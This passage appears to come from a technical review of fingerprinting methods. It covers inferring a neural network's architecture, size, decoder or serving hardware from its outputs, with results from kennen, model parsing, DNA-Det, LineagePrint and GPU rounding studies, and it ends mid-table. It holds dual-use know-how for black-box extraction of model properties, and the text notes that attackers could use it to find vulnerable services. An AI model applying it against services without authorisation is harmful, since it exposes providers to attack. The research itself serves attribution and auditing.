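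### Hidden networks unlike the training networks

In a harder test, Oh and colleagues trained the metamodel on networks with two or three layers of each type and tested it on networks with four. They scored only its predictions of the other features, because its training data included no four-layer examples. kennen-io kept 80.7% of its advantage over chance, compared with 92.0% when only the number of convolutional layers was new and 70.0% when the training algorithm and batch size were both new. In a conference poster, Oh and colleagues state that the method keeps about 80% of its accuracy when one or two features differ.

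However, all of those networks were trained on the same collection of digits, and the method depends heavily on this. In *DREAM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to recognise seven kinds of object in photographs, cartoons or sketches. A kennen metamodel that had learned from networks trained on cartoons was about 80% accurate on another such network, but about 40% accurate on networks of the same architecture that were trained on photographs or sketches. Guessing would have been 39.8% accurate.

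Li and colleagues tried to fix this by training the metamodel on networks from several collections of images and removing whatever distinguished one collection from another. They tested it on networks trained on a collection left out of its training. Average accuracy was between 48.7% and 52.4% for object classifiers, and between 48.0% and 56.9% for digit classifiers. The metamodel was more accurate than a version of kennen trained on the same mixture, but even its best average was only about 28% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy. Some features were much easier to detect than others. On one collection of digits, the metamodel detected batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals inside the network, with 91.0% accuracy.

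Unfamiliar combinations of features reduced the metamodel's accuracy much less than unfamiliar data did. Accuracy fell only from 52.4% to 51.5% when the metamodel had seen none of the hidden photograph networks' combinations of features. The method also works to some extent on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with attention layers. Average accuracy on these was 47.2%, compared with 27.9% for guessing.

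Training thousands of large image classifiers was impractical, so Oh and colleagues used 19 public networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection. These came from five families: SqueezeNet, VGG, VGG with batch normalisation, ResNet and DenseNet. The researchers held out one network from each family, trained kennen-o on the others, and used it to predict the family of each held-out network. Its accuracy was 90.4% with 100 images and 94.8% with 1,000, against 20% for guessing. Knowing the family also helped them design image changes that cause misclassification, raising the hidden classifier's error rate from 82.2% to 85.7%.

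The metamodel's training set always included relatives of the hidden network. The test therefore shows that the metamodel can identify which known family a new network belongs to. It doesn't show which components the metamodel detected, because members of a family share many features, and any of those features could have revealed the family.

### Parsing an image generator

Model parsing means predicting a generator's hyperparameters (the design and training choices its developers made) from an image it produced. The investigator may have no access to the generator.

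*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) tests whether architecture affects the output of diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in steps. Models trained on the same 1,000 photographs of faces, and started from the same noise, produced different images when the architecture of the noise-removing network varied slightly. This is evidence that architecture affects the image, although inferring the architecture from an image is a harder problem.

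Asnani, Yin and colleagues (*Reverse Engineering of Generative Models*, 2021) collected 1,000 images from each of 116 generators, most of them GANs. For each generator they recorded 15 facts about its architecture and whether its developers had used each of 10 loss functions (measures of error to minimise in training). One network extracts a faint pattern from an image, and a second predicts the 25 facts from that pattern. The second network first predicts the values typical of a group of similar generators, then adjusts them for the individual generator. The researchers trained the networks on 104 generators and tested them on the other 12, repeating this with four different test sets.

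In *Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network*, Guo, Asnani and colleagues (2023) added a graph of how often each feature occurs alongside each of the others in real generators. For instance, generators with more layers usually have more parameters, and those that use the L1 loss function rarely use L2. Their network uses these links to make its predictions consistent with one another.

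The results below are for the original 116 generators. The error is the average gap between predicted and true values after rescaling each numerical feature to between 0 and 1. The generators had between 5 and 95 layers, so an error of 0.149 on that feature would be about 13 layers. The F1 score, used for features with a few fixed options, combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. A perfect score is 1.

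| Method | Error, numerical features | F1, other architecture features | F1, loss functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on shuffled facts | 0.184 | 0.529 | 0.636 |
| Always guessing the average or commonest value | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.751 |
| Asnani and colleagues | 0.149 | 0.718 | 0.813 |
| Guo and colleagues | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.841 |

These methods can extract some information about a network's design from its images, but not much. Asnani and colleagues reduced the numerical error by about 9% compared with always guessing the average, and Guo and colleagues reduced it by about 21%. Asnani and colleagues suggest that practical use would require an error below 0.1 and an F1 score above 0.9. Neither method meets these thresholds, even on a collection of 140 generators where Guo and colleagues did better, with an error of 0.120 and F1 scores of 0.795 and 0.846.

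Extra images from the same generator reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. In a test on face generators, Asnani and colleagues got an error of 0.215 from one image, 0.151 from ten and 0.145 from a hundred. The error on face generators was also lower when the method had learned from other face generators (0.139) than when it had learned only from generators of non-face images (0.213).

### Design features that occur together

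Real developers don't choose features at random, so a classifier may predict a component correctly because it has recognised the type of model. Guo and colleagues use a graph to represent which features tend to occur together. On the 140 generators, replacing the graph with ordinary layers lowered the F1 score for architecture from 0.795 to 0.757, so part of the method's accuracy probably comes from these associations. They also suggest that architecture was easier to predict in the larger collection because it included diffusion models, whose architectures are alike. A classifier that recognises a diffusion model can predict its usual features without detecting a separate trace of each one.

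A collection might contain four families of ten networks each, with only families A and B using batch normalisation. If an investigator holds out a few networks at random, the training set will still contain relatives of any hidden network from A. A metamodel can identify the family from any quirk its members share, and predict batch normalisation because the other members use it. It could score 100% even if batch normalisation had no effect on the networks' outputs.

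Now suppose the investigator removes all of family A from training and tests on it. The metamodel can no longer answer by recognising the family, so it has to rely on something that A shares with B but not with C or D. If its accuracy stays high, the trace probably comes from batch normalisation or something else A and B share. If its accuracy falls sharply, its success on the random split probably came from recognising families.

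Testing on a held-out family can still mislead if the reference set is confounded, for instance if A and B are GANs while C and D are diffusion models. The remedy is again to include networks that differ in batch normalisation but are otherwise alike. The kennen digit networks came close to this because their designs were drawn at random, and the ImageNet networks include VGG both with and without batch normalisation. One could train a metamodel to detect batch normalisation using ResNet and DenseNet, which have it, and SqueezeNet, which doesn't, then test whether it separates the two kinds of VGG. Eleven training networks would be very few, but the test would check for detection of batch normalisation rather than of the family.

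The published tests of model parsing are easier than this. Asnani and colleagues put GANs in both the training set and every test set. When they later tested seven diffusion models, they held out three at a time and left the other four in training. The error was 0.189, against 0.240 with shuffled facts, but this doesn't show how the method would do on a diffusion model if there were none in training. The large number of images doesn't help much either, because a training set of 104,000 images from 104 generators contains only 104 examples of a generator's design, and fewer independent ones if many of the generators are related.

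A metamodel also can't predict an option outside the set it was given. Guo and colleagues note that theirs can't predict LeakyReLU, a common activation function, because it wasn't on their list. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) defines architecture inference attacks as choosing from a fixed set of architectures, so an attack on a network with a new architecture will still return one from that set.

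### Language models

Little comparable work exists on language models, and there seems to be no equivalent of the kennen collection, which contains thousands of models whose features vary independently. Researchers mostly rely on public models, whose features tend to occur together. The closest work in method is probably *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026), which converts models' answers to a set of queries into numerical representations, infers the models' properties from these, and studies how the choice of queries affects the result.

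Most of the other recent work estimates size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its score on about 1,300 questions, many of them about obscure facts such as the founding year of a little-known institution. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and larger models can store more. Across 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% prediction interval ran from about 1/3.2 of the predicted size to about 3.2 times the predicted size.

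The calibration set still included models from the same family as each left-out model. This matters less than it would for a neural metamodel, since Li fitted only a straight line, which can't memorise families. But models from the same family tend to have similar errors. The method overestimated the size of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models by factors of about 3.5 to 4.2, and put several small Qwen models at 0.3 to 0.4 times their true size. A new family could have its own bias, and testing more models from that family wouldn't remove it.

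Training can also change a model's score without changing its size. The estimate was about 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds. For mixture-of-experts models, the score followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number active for each token, which fits the idea that facts are spread across all the experts.

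*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) infers model size from memorised text instead of obscure facts. It distinguishes estimating a model's size from the easier problem of deciding which of two models is larger, and argues that only size gaps of 40% or more matter in practice.

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimated width, depth and size without the logit-bias setting that earlier attacks needed. Their method needs only the log-probability of each token the model outputs. They sample repeatedly from strange prompts to collect log-probabilities for the same tokens under many prompts, then estimate the width from the resulting matrix. Across 32 open models the average error was 23%, and four widths were exactly right. The method uses an enormous number of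 tokens, typically about 400 billion per model.

They estimate depth from the time a model takes to begin answering a long prompt:

time ≈ β × depth × (prompt length)² × width + α

They find β and α using models of known design, then solve for the hidden model's depth and use another formula to estimate its number of parameters. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average errors in depth and size were around 50%, even with the true width supplied. The size formula also assumes a standard Llama-style design and, where possible, uses the model's known proportions, which wouldn't be available for a truly hidden model.

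The Qwen 3.5 family did not fit the common timing line. An investigator unfamiliar with the family could not detect this mismatch from the timings alone, because a different β changes them in the same way as a different depth. If a family's true β were 1.5 times the fitted value, a model with 32 layers would appear to have 48. Ellis and colleagues suggest identifying the family before estimating the depth, but this works only if the investigator already has models from that family for comparison.

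## Traces of architecture, weights and decoder in generated images

A metamodel can predict a feature of a generator's design from an image even if nobody knows how that feature affects the image. The effect of the layers that enlarge an image is simple enough to calculate, and the calculation suggests that some traces of a design should survive retraining. Experiments on older and newer image generators seem to give conflicting results on whether they do.

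### How enlarging an image leaves a pattern

An image generator usually starts with a small grid of numbers and enlarges it in steps, often doubling the width and height each time. The grids that pass between its layers are called feature maps. One way to double a feature map is to insert a zero after every value and then apply a filter, which fills the gaps by mixing neighbouring values.

Take one row of N values, x(0) to x(N − 1). Its frequency spectrum X(k) gives the strength of the wave that completes k cycles across the row:

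X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N)

Inserting the zeros produces a row y of length 2N, in which y(2n) = x(n). The zeros add nothing to the sum, so the new spectrum is

Y(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πik(2n)/(2N)) = X(k mod N)

Since k now runs from 0 to 2N − 1, the old spectrum appears twice. The second copy adds waves that are too fine for the original row to hold. The filter then multiplies each frequency by a factor H(k), so the final spectrum is

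Z(k) = H(k) · X(k mod N)

For example, the row (1, 0, −1, 0) is a wave with one cycle. Inserting zeros gives (1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0), which contains the same one-cycle wave and an equally strong wave with three cycles. An ideal filter would remove the three-cycle wave. Two common methods only weaken it:

| Method | Result | Three-cycle wave, relative to the one-cycle wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour (repeat each value) | 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0 | 41% |
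| Linear (average the neighbours) | 1, ½, 0, −½, −1, −½, 0, ½ | 17% |

The same thing happens along the rows and columns of an image, where the linear method is called bilinear. Some generators instead learn the filter during training, and then the strength of the copies depends on the weights. The position of the copies still depends only on the design. Later layers change the pattern, so the formula can't predict the spectrum of a finished image. But a filter works the same way at every position, so any pattern it leaves should extend across the whole image.

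### Architecture and seed in pictures from GANs

*Deepfake Network Architecture Attribution* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) looked for traces of architecture in faces generated by four GANs (ProGAN, MMDGAN, SNGAN and InfoMaxGAN). Each picture was cut into a 4 × 4 grid, and a classifier was trained on patches from a single position. When tested across the grid, it was more than 90% accurate at almost every position. The test was then repeated with four ProGAN models that differed only in random seed. A classifier trained on a patch near the centre was 99% accurate there, but only around 50% at many other positions.

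They conclude that architecture leaves the same trace throughout a picture, while the trace of the weights varies with position. The experiment only partly supports this. The four copies were told apart at other positions more often than the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the seed's trace carries over. This makes sense because a network also applies its learned filters across the whole picture. The four GANs with different architectures also had different weights, which could have contributed to the trace they left everywhere.

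Retraining is a better test, because it changes the weights but keeps the architecture. To identify architectures after retraining, Yang and colleagues built DNA-Det, a classifier meant to ignore local detail. They first trained it to recognise 170 kinds of image processing, such as blurring and resampling, some of which resemble what a generator's layers do. They then trained it to recognise architectures from small random patches, using a loss function that makes it represent patches from the same architecture similarly, whatever part of the picture they come from. The training set contained real photographs and images from one model of each architecture. The test models had the same architectures but different weights.

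The accuracies below, in percent, are for classifiers trained on face generators. Random guessing would score 20%. The older classifier is the one Yu and colleagues used to tell apart copies of a single GAN.

| What changed in the test models | DNA-Det | Older classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random seed | 99.99 | 83.50 |
| Loss function | 99.53 | 87.10 |
| Fine-tuning on other pictures | 97.65 | 35.21 |
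| Training from scratch on bedrooms | 94.95 | 38.54 |

In the reverse test, with classifiers trained on bedroom generators and tested on face generators, DNA-Det scored 83.45% and the older classifier scored 21.88%. On a larger collection of 59 GANs with ten architectures, DNA-Det was 92.94% accurate on models that made new kinds of picture, while the older classifier was 53.21% accurate. These results are strong evidence that a GAN's architecture leaves a trace that remains after retraining.

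The mistakes give some idea of which components leave it. DNA-Det tended to confuse SNGAN with InfoMaxGAN and with ProGAN, and SNGAN shares a component with each:

| Generator | Block type | Upsampling | Normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProGAN | DCGAN | Nearest neighbour | Pixel |
| MMDGAN | ResNet | Depth to space | Batch |
| SNGAN | ResNet | Nearest neighbour | Batch |
| InfoMaxGAN | ResNet | Bilinear | Batch |

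A block is a group of layers that the generator repeats, and a ResNet block has a shortcut that carries its input around those layers. Depth-to-space upsampling interleaves several small feature maps to make a larger one. Yang and colleagues infer that block structure and upsampling each leave a trace, and that their classifier, DNA-Det, sometimes picks up only one of them. A shared block type isn't enough to cause confusion, since MMDGAN and SNGAN have the same type and aren't listed among the pairs that DNA-Det confused.

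The most useful comparison is between SNGAN and InfoMaxGAN. According to the layer-by-layer descriptions in the appendix, their generators differ only in upsampling, which is nearest neighbour in one and bilinear in the other. Their loss functions also differ, but DNA-Det is unlikely to tell them apart that way, because it almost always recognised the architecture of SSGAN, a model in the loss-function test that has InfoMaxGAN's generator and a different loss. DNA-Det therefore probably distinguishes the two by their upsampling, as the 41% and 17% in the calculation suggest. This is fairly good evidence that an image can reveal the presence of a particular component, although it rests on one pair of designs.

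### Models that share a decoder

Many newer generators are latent diffusion models, in which a denoising network works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder then expands the latent into pixels. The decoder is one half of an autoencoder, and the other half, the encoder, turns pictures into latents. Developers often reuse an existing autoencoder, so two models with unrelated denoising networks can have the same decoder.

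A classifier can tell image generators apart even when their decoders leave the same upsampling pattern. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a small network that classifies patches of 64 × 64 raw pixels and averages the scores over the picture. It identified the right generator out of 25 for 98.9% of pictures, although about ten of the 25 share the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Something other than the decoder must therefore leave a trace. The denoising network's weights are the obvious candidate, but each generator made all its pictures with one set of sampling settings, such as the number of denoising steps. Livne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the settings.

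A shared decoder also seems to leave a trace. On a second collection of 27 generators, Livne and colleagues averaged the network's internal features for each generator and grouped generators with similar averages, without using any information about which were related. Five SDXL variants ended up together, as did seven of the eight models in the Flux family. Those seven included HiDream, a separately developed model that reuses Flux's autoencoder. A decoder trace would produce this grouping, but HiDream is a single case, and clustering can't show which shared property caused it to group with the Flux models.

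They also tested which frequencies in a picture the network uses. Accuracy was 46.1% after they removed the lower half of the frequency range and 13.8% after they removed the upper half. They then added the high frequencies from one generator's pictures to photographs, plain grey fields and other generators' pictures. The stronger the added frequencies were, the more often the network identified the generator they came from. They used all frequencies above 0.25 cycles per pixel, which is exactly where a final twofold upsampling step would put its second copy of the spectrum. Ordinary fine detail also lies in that range, so the experiment doesn't show that upsampling made the trace.

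Lower frequencies can also carry a fingerprint. Livne and colleagues found that the same kind of network relied mostly on these when trained on compressed, blurred and resized pictures as well as clean ones. It was 83.3% accurate without the upper half of the frequency range and 27.6% accurate without the lower half. A generator can therefore leave several traces, and a classifier's training affects which of them it uses.

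### Fingerprints averaged over a set of pictures

To test individual components, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, used a fingerprint called LineagePrint that comes from a set of pictures instead of a single one. They start with an existing detector of generated images, which turns each picture x into a list of 384 numbers, φ(x). They then look for directions in this 384-dimensional space along which known generators differ a lot compared with how much one generator's pictures vary. Projecting onto those directions removes much of the variation that comes from a picture's content. The fingerprint of a set S of k pictures is

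f(S) = (1/k) Σ Wᵀφ(x) − m

where W contains the chosen directions. The last term, m, is the average for a separate pool of generated pictures that have been through the same compression and resizing as S. Subtracting it removes shifts that the processing causes in all pictures alike.

Averaging over several pictures from one generator helps because the differences between them partly cancel out, while the generator's own contribution stays the same. If the pictures are independent, the average of 16 has a quarter of the random variation of a single picture. Chen and colleagues tested how well LineagePrint separated 29 unfamiliar models from 12 known generators. The AUROC was 0.63 with one picture, 0.89 with eight and 0.92 with 16. With eight pictures and the same averaging and centring, the best of four standard methods for spotting unfamiliar sources scored 0.82, and a classifier trained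 on the same features scored 0.89, the same as LineagePrint.

The method depends on knowing how the test pictures were processed. The threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms. The actual rate was 2% when the pictures used for centring and setting the threshold had the same processing as the test pictures, but 35% when the centring and threshold pictures were unprocessed. In a separate test, centring on real photographs instead of generated pictures reduced the AUROC to 0.37, which is worse than guessing.

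To identify a generator's family, Chen and colleagues assigned each set of 16 pictures to the nearest known base model. They used a similar distance measure, based on directions that separate about 2,200 community generators. In a tree of 18 related models, the average distance was 3.30 within a family and 6.62 between families.

### Replacing the decoder

Chen and colleagues then changed one part of a generator at a time. In the main experiment, they decoded latents from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) with the decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 (SD2.1). The attribution moved to SD2.1 for all 24 sets of pictures. In the reverse swap, it moved from SD2.1 to SD1.5 for 23 of 24 sets.

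A decoder can only read the kind of latent it was made for, so most of the tests on other families used a round trip instead. This means passing a finished picture through another model's encoder and decoder. The table covers both kinds of test, and includes FLUX.1 and SD3.5, two newer families:

| Test | Sets that kept their attribution, of 24 | Distance moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SD1.5 latents, own decoder again | 24 | 0.04 |
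| SD1.5 latents, SD2.1 decoder | 0 | 1.81 |
| SD2.1 latents, SD1.5 decoder | 1 | 1.83 |
| SD1.5 latents, small decoder of another design | 24 | 3.69 |
| SDXL latents, small decoder of another design | 24 | 4.66 |
| SD1.5 pictures, SDXL round trip | 0 | 1.99 |
| SDXL pictures, four round trips | 24 each | 0.48–1.84 |
| FLUX.1 pictures, four round trips | 19–24 | 0.53–3.47 |
| SD3.5 pictures, four round trips | 22–24 | 0.50–4.00 |

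The decoder swap is stronger evidence than any classifier's accuracy because the latents stay identical and only the decoder changes. Two generators that a classifier can tell apart usually differ in architecture, weights, training data and settings, any of which could be the reason. Running SD1.5's own decoder a second time moved the fingerprint by just 0.04, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the swap's move of 1.81, and the decoder must have caused it. The swap is therefore evidence that the decoder contributed to the output, whereas the classification results are evidence of identity or, at best, presence.

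However, SD1.5 and SD2.1 have very similar fingerprints, so a fairly small shift in the right direction is enough to change the attribution from SD1.5 to SD2.1. The swapped pictures moved 1.81 and ended up 90% of the way along the line between the two fingerprints, which can therefore be only about 2.0 apart. The average distance in these tests was 4.13 between models of one family and 7.50 between families. The small decoder moved SD1.5's fingerprint twice as far without changing the attribution. When Chen and colleagues counted SD1 and SD2 as a single family, all ten decoder swaps that they had chosen to test met their threshold of 20 sets out of 24.

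For SDXL, FLUX.1 and SD3.5, the decoder seems to matter less. The round trips are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the original decoder made the pictures and some of the trace it left may survive the second encoding. The test with the small decoder is better evidence, since those pictures were made without SDXL's own decoder. All 24 sets still matched SDXL, even though the fingerprint moved by more than the average distance within a family. So SDXL's usual decoder affects the fingerprint but isn't necessary for the attribution.

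The swap also doesn't let an outsider infer the decoder from an attribution. Pictures from SD1.5 match SD2.1 after decoding with SD2.1's decoder, but also after a round trip through SDXL's autoencoder. A match with SD2.1 alone doesn't distinguish these cases from each other or from ordinary SD2.1 pictures. Repeating the experiment would require the latents, which don't come with a published picture.

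### Resolution and other settings

A change of settings can have a larger effect on a fingerprint than a change of decoder. SDXL normally makes pictures 1,024 pixels wide. When Chen and colleagues had it make pictures 512 pixels wide, with the same weights and decoder, its fingerprint moved by 8.07 and none of the 24 sets still matched SDXL. Nearly all of them matched SD2.1, which normally works at 512 pixels.

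LineagePrint still matched all 24 sets to SDXL when finished SDXL pictures were shrunk to 512 pixels, so the change comes from generating at the lower resolution. One possible reason is that LineagePrint shrinks every picture to 256 pixels before analysing it, so a pattern that is a fixed number of pixels wide would end up at a different scale depending on the original resolution. But this can't fully explain the change, because SDXL-Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL, matched SDXL in every set even though its pictures were 512 pixels wide.

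The practical remedy is to add reference fingerprints at the same resolution as the unknown pictures. With these, 182 of 192 image sets from four relatives of FLUX.1 and SD3.5, at 512 and 768 pixels, matched the right base model. It failed for DreamShaper-XL, a fine-tune of SDXL, whose 24 sets all still matched SD1.5 or SD2.1.

Other settings had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues increased the number of denoising steps for SDXL from 30 to 50 and reduced the guidance setting, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, from 7.0 to 5.0. The fingerprint moved by 2.61 but stayed nearest to SDXL. This partly answers the question Livne and colleagues left open, since settings contribute to a fingerprint and can sometimes affect it more than the weights do.

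### Fine-tuned and merged models

Chen and colleagues sorted descendants of the Stable Diffusion models by how much their developers had changed them. The lightly changed group contained a sibling version, a higher-resolution relative, a distilled model, a general-purpose fine-tune and four merges with a base model. The heavily changed group contained five models trained towards a distinct style, such as anime or photorealism. LineagePrint traced 551 of 576 sets from the lightly changed group to the right base model, but only 1 of 360 from the heavily changed group.

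Four of the five heavily style-trained models come from SD1.5, but all four have different autoencoder weights from it. Their image sets nearly always matched SD2.1, as SD1.5's own images did after the decoder swap. When Chen and colleagues decoded Openjourney's latents with SD1.5's decoder, all 24 sets matched SD1.5, so Openjourney's earlier mismatch came from its decoder rather than its style training. With the same change, only 11 of DreamShaper-8's 24 sets matched SD1.5, so its fine-tuning probably played a part as well.

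The fifth heavy model, Animagine-XL-3.1, is better evidence that fine-tuning can hide a base model. According to its documentation, it uses the same autoencoder as SDXL. Even when Animagine's latents were decoded with SDXL's decoder, all 24 sets still matched Playground v2, a model from a different developer.

Results on the newer families were also mixed. Chen and colleagues chose three distilled or faster descendants of FLUX.1 and SD3.5 before the test, and LineagePrint traced 205 of the 216 sets from these models. But it traced at most 4% of the sets from each of four other relatives, including the official distilled version of SD3.5. The distance to the right base can still be informative when another base is nearer. Across 25 relatives in five families, this distance separated members of a family from other models with an AUROC of 0.92.

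Chen and colleagues merged SD1.5 with DreamShaper-8, taking 25%, 50% or 75% of the weights from DreamShaper-8. The fingerprints of the merges were 14%, 29% and 47% of the way from SD1.5 to DreamShaper-8, which is the right order but closer to SD1.5 than the proportions would suggest. This may be partly because all three merges kept SD1.5's autoencoder. The autoencoder can't be the only reason for such a gap, because an equal merge of two FLUX.1 models that share an autoencoder was only 20% of the way from the first parent to the second. A merge's position therefore can't be used to calculate how much of each parent it contains.

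Finally, in a small controlled experiment, Chen and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune SD1.5 and SDXL, each once on 1,200 photographs and once on 1,221 anime illustrations. In fingerprints made with features from a detector of generated images, the choice of base model explained 61% of the variation among the four fine-tuned models, and the style explained 24%. With features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, the base model explained 24% and the style 57%. The detector's features are therefore better for tracing a base model, while CLIP's features mostly reflect what the pictures look like.

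The 61% covers everything that differs between SD1.5 and SDXL, including architecture, weights, decoder and resolution, so it can't be assigned to any one of them. There were also only four training runs, and one behaved differently from the rest. SDXL fine-tuned on photographs ended up 6.82 from the original SDXL, slightly more than the distance between SDXL and SD1.5, and its nearest base model was SD2.1.

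The fingerprint is much better at identifying a family than an individual fine-tune. For 495 community fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion, LineagePrint identified the correct family out of two 87% of the time with sets of eight. But with 1,024 community generators in the reference set, its AUROC for detecting a generator outside it was only 0.57.

### Why retrained models match in one study and not the other

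Playground v2 is the main challenge to the idea that architecture leaves a lasting trace. Its developers trained it from scratch using SDXL's architecture and autoencoder. Its average distance was 6.85 from the SDXL family, 7.02 from the SD1 family and 6.46 from the SD2 family, so it looked no more like SDXL than like models with a different architecture. By contrast, DNA-Det nearly always recognised a retrained GAN's architecture in tests by Yang and colleagues.

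The type of generator may be part of the explanation. All of a GAN's layers, including its upsampling layers, lead directly to pixels. In a latent diffusion model, most of the architecture is in the denoising network, whose effects have to pass through the decoder. The decoder could therefore hide traces of the denoising network's architecture. This doesn't explain why Playground v2 and SDXL look so different, though, since they share a decoder and any trace it leaves should make them more alike.

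That trace may not show in LineagePrint's features because Chen and colleagues shrank pictures from 1,024 to 256 pixels, whereas Yang and colleagues enlarged theirs from 128 to 512 pixels to magnify fine patterns. A picture 256 pixels wide can't hold the frequencies where the decoder's last two doublings of resolution put copies of the spectrum, so most of the upsampling pattern should be gone. The network built by Livne and colleagues analysed patches at their original resolution and grouped HiDream with the models whose decoder it shares. In a test on 25 unfamiliar models, Chen and colleagues found that LineagePrint worked better on crops at the original resolution, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.82. They didn't report the distance between Playground v2 and SDXL on such crops.

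The best-supported explanation is that the classifiers were trained differently. Yang and colleagues also added their patch training, which rewards a classifier for finding the same trace all over a picture, to the older classifier. On face generators, with the same generators, pictures and labels, this raised its accuracy on models trained on a new dataset from 38.54% to 90.51%. Had they tried only the original version, they might have concluded that a GAN's architecture leaves no trace that survives retraining. LineagePrint's features come from a detector that learned only to separate real pictures from generated ones, and its directions are those that best separate individual generators. Neither step favours a trace that retrained models share, so the failure to match Playground v2 with SDXL is only weak evidence that their common architecture leaves no trace.

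Different guidance settings might also account for some of the gap. Chen and colleagues used 3.0 for Playground v2 and 7.0 for SDXL. Their test suggests that the setting matters, but probably not enough to explain a distance of 6.85.

Playground v2 is also only one model, and SD3.5-medium suggests the opposite. It is smaller than SD3.5-large and its developers trained it separately, yet 96% of its sets matched SD3.5-large. The two share an autoencoder and text encoders, but that can't be sufficient for a match, because FLUX.1-Krea-dev shares the same components with FLUX.1-dev and none of its sets matched. Similar training data might explain why the two SD3.5 models match, but Chen and colleagues didn't vary the data separately.

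A more direct test would train DNA-Det on latent diffusion models, with SDXL as one of the architectures, and then run it on full-resolution images from Playground v2. If it classified them as SDXL, the two models would have to share a trace that LineagePrint does not detect. That trace could still come from their common decoder, so researchers would need to repeat the test after decoding Playground v2's latents with a different decoder.

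## Identifying the software and hardware that ran a language model

A language model's answers also depend on the program and the chip that run it. These components don't change the weights, and in theory they all do the same calculation, but they can be told apart because different systems round their results differently. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, identified the software and hardware behind a model from the text of its answers alone. A customer could use their method to check that a service runs on the chips she is paying for, and an attacker could use it to find services whose software has a known security flaw.

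### How rounding changes the text

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Language models usually run in a 16-bit format such as BF16, which can only store numbers just above 1 in steps of about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If a computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 and 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1.

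A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, splits long sums among many small processors and then combines the partial results. Wimbauer and colleagues show the effect on the result with two 100 × 100 matrices, A, whose entries are all 0.02, and B, whose entries are all 0.005. The trace of AᵀB is the sum of 10,000 products, each equal to 0.0001, so its true value is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, an Nvidia A100 gives 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 gives 0.99999905.

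*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) attributes such differences to two causes. Software libraries use different matrix multiplication routines on different GPUs, and these routines add numbers in different orders. The GPUs' specialised matrix units also round in undocumented ways that vary between generations.

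Most of these errors have no visible effect. At temperature zero, a model outputs the token with the highest logit. Cooper and colleagues found that the typical gap between the top two logits was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, while changing the GPU typically shifted the gap by only about 0.06. But at about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1, which makes the top token at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up, so a small shift can change the output token. Every later token can then differ too, because the model continues from different text. At least two of the three GPUs produced different text for between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark.

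Wimbauer and colleagues give an example in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to answer yes or no to the question "Did England lose a game in the 1966 World Cup?"

| Engine | Attention backend | GPU | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 0.3775 | 0.6224 |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.5622 | 0.4378 |

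These probabilities imply that "No" leads by 0.5 logits in the first row, the two answers tie in the second, and "Yes" leads by 0.25 logits in the third. The gaps are probably round numbers because BF16 stores logits of this size in coarse steps, which also makes exact ties more likely. Which token is chosen in a tie depends on the software. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found in *The Silent Hyperparameter* that the PyTorch library picks the token with the lowest ID, while the LMDeploy engine picks one arbitrarily.

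### Thirty systems and four sets of prompts

Wimbauer and colleagues tried to identify the inference engine, the attention backend and the GPU. The inference engine is the program that loads the model, schedules requests and manages memory, and they tested vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and LMDeploy. The attention backend is the code for the model's attention layers, in which each token draws information from earlier ones. They tested FlashAttention, FlashInfer, Triton, TRT-LLM, PyTorch and TurboMind. The GPU was an Nvidia H100, A100 or L4. Only ten pairs of engine and backend work together, so with three GPUs there were 30 systems. Each system ran three small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B.

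A model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, in several chunks if the prompt is long. It then generates its answer one token at a time, keeping intermediate results in a cache so that it doesn't have to repeat work. Rounding can differ at each stage, so the researchers wrote a set of prompts for each:

| Prompts | Number | Task | Main stage exercised | Score for an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
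| Rare token | 1,700 | Recall an unusual string from unrelated text | Generating tokens one at a time | 1 if it contains the string, otherwise 0 |
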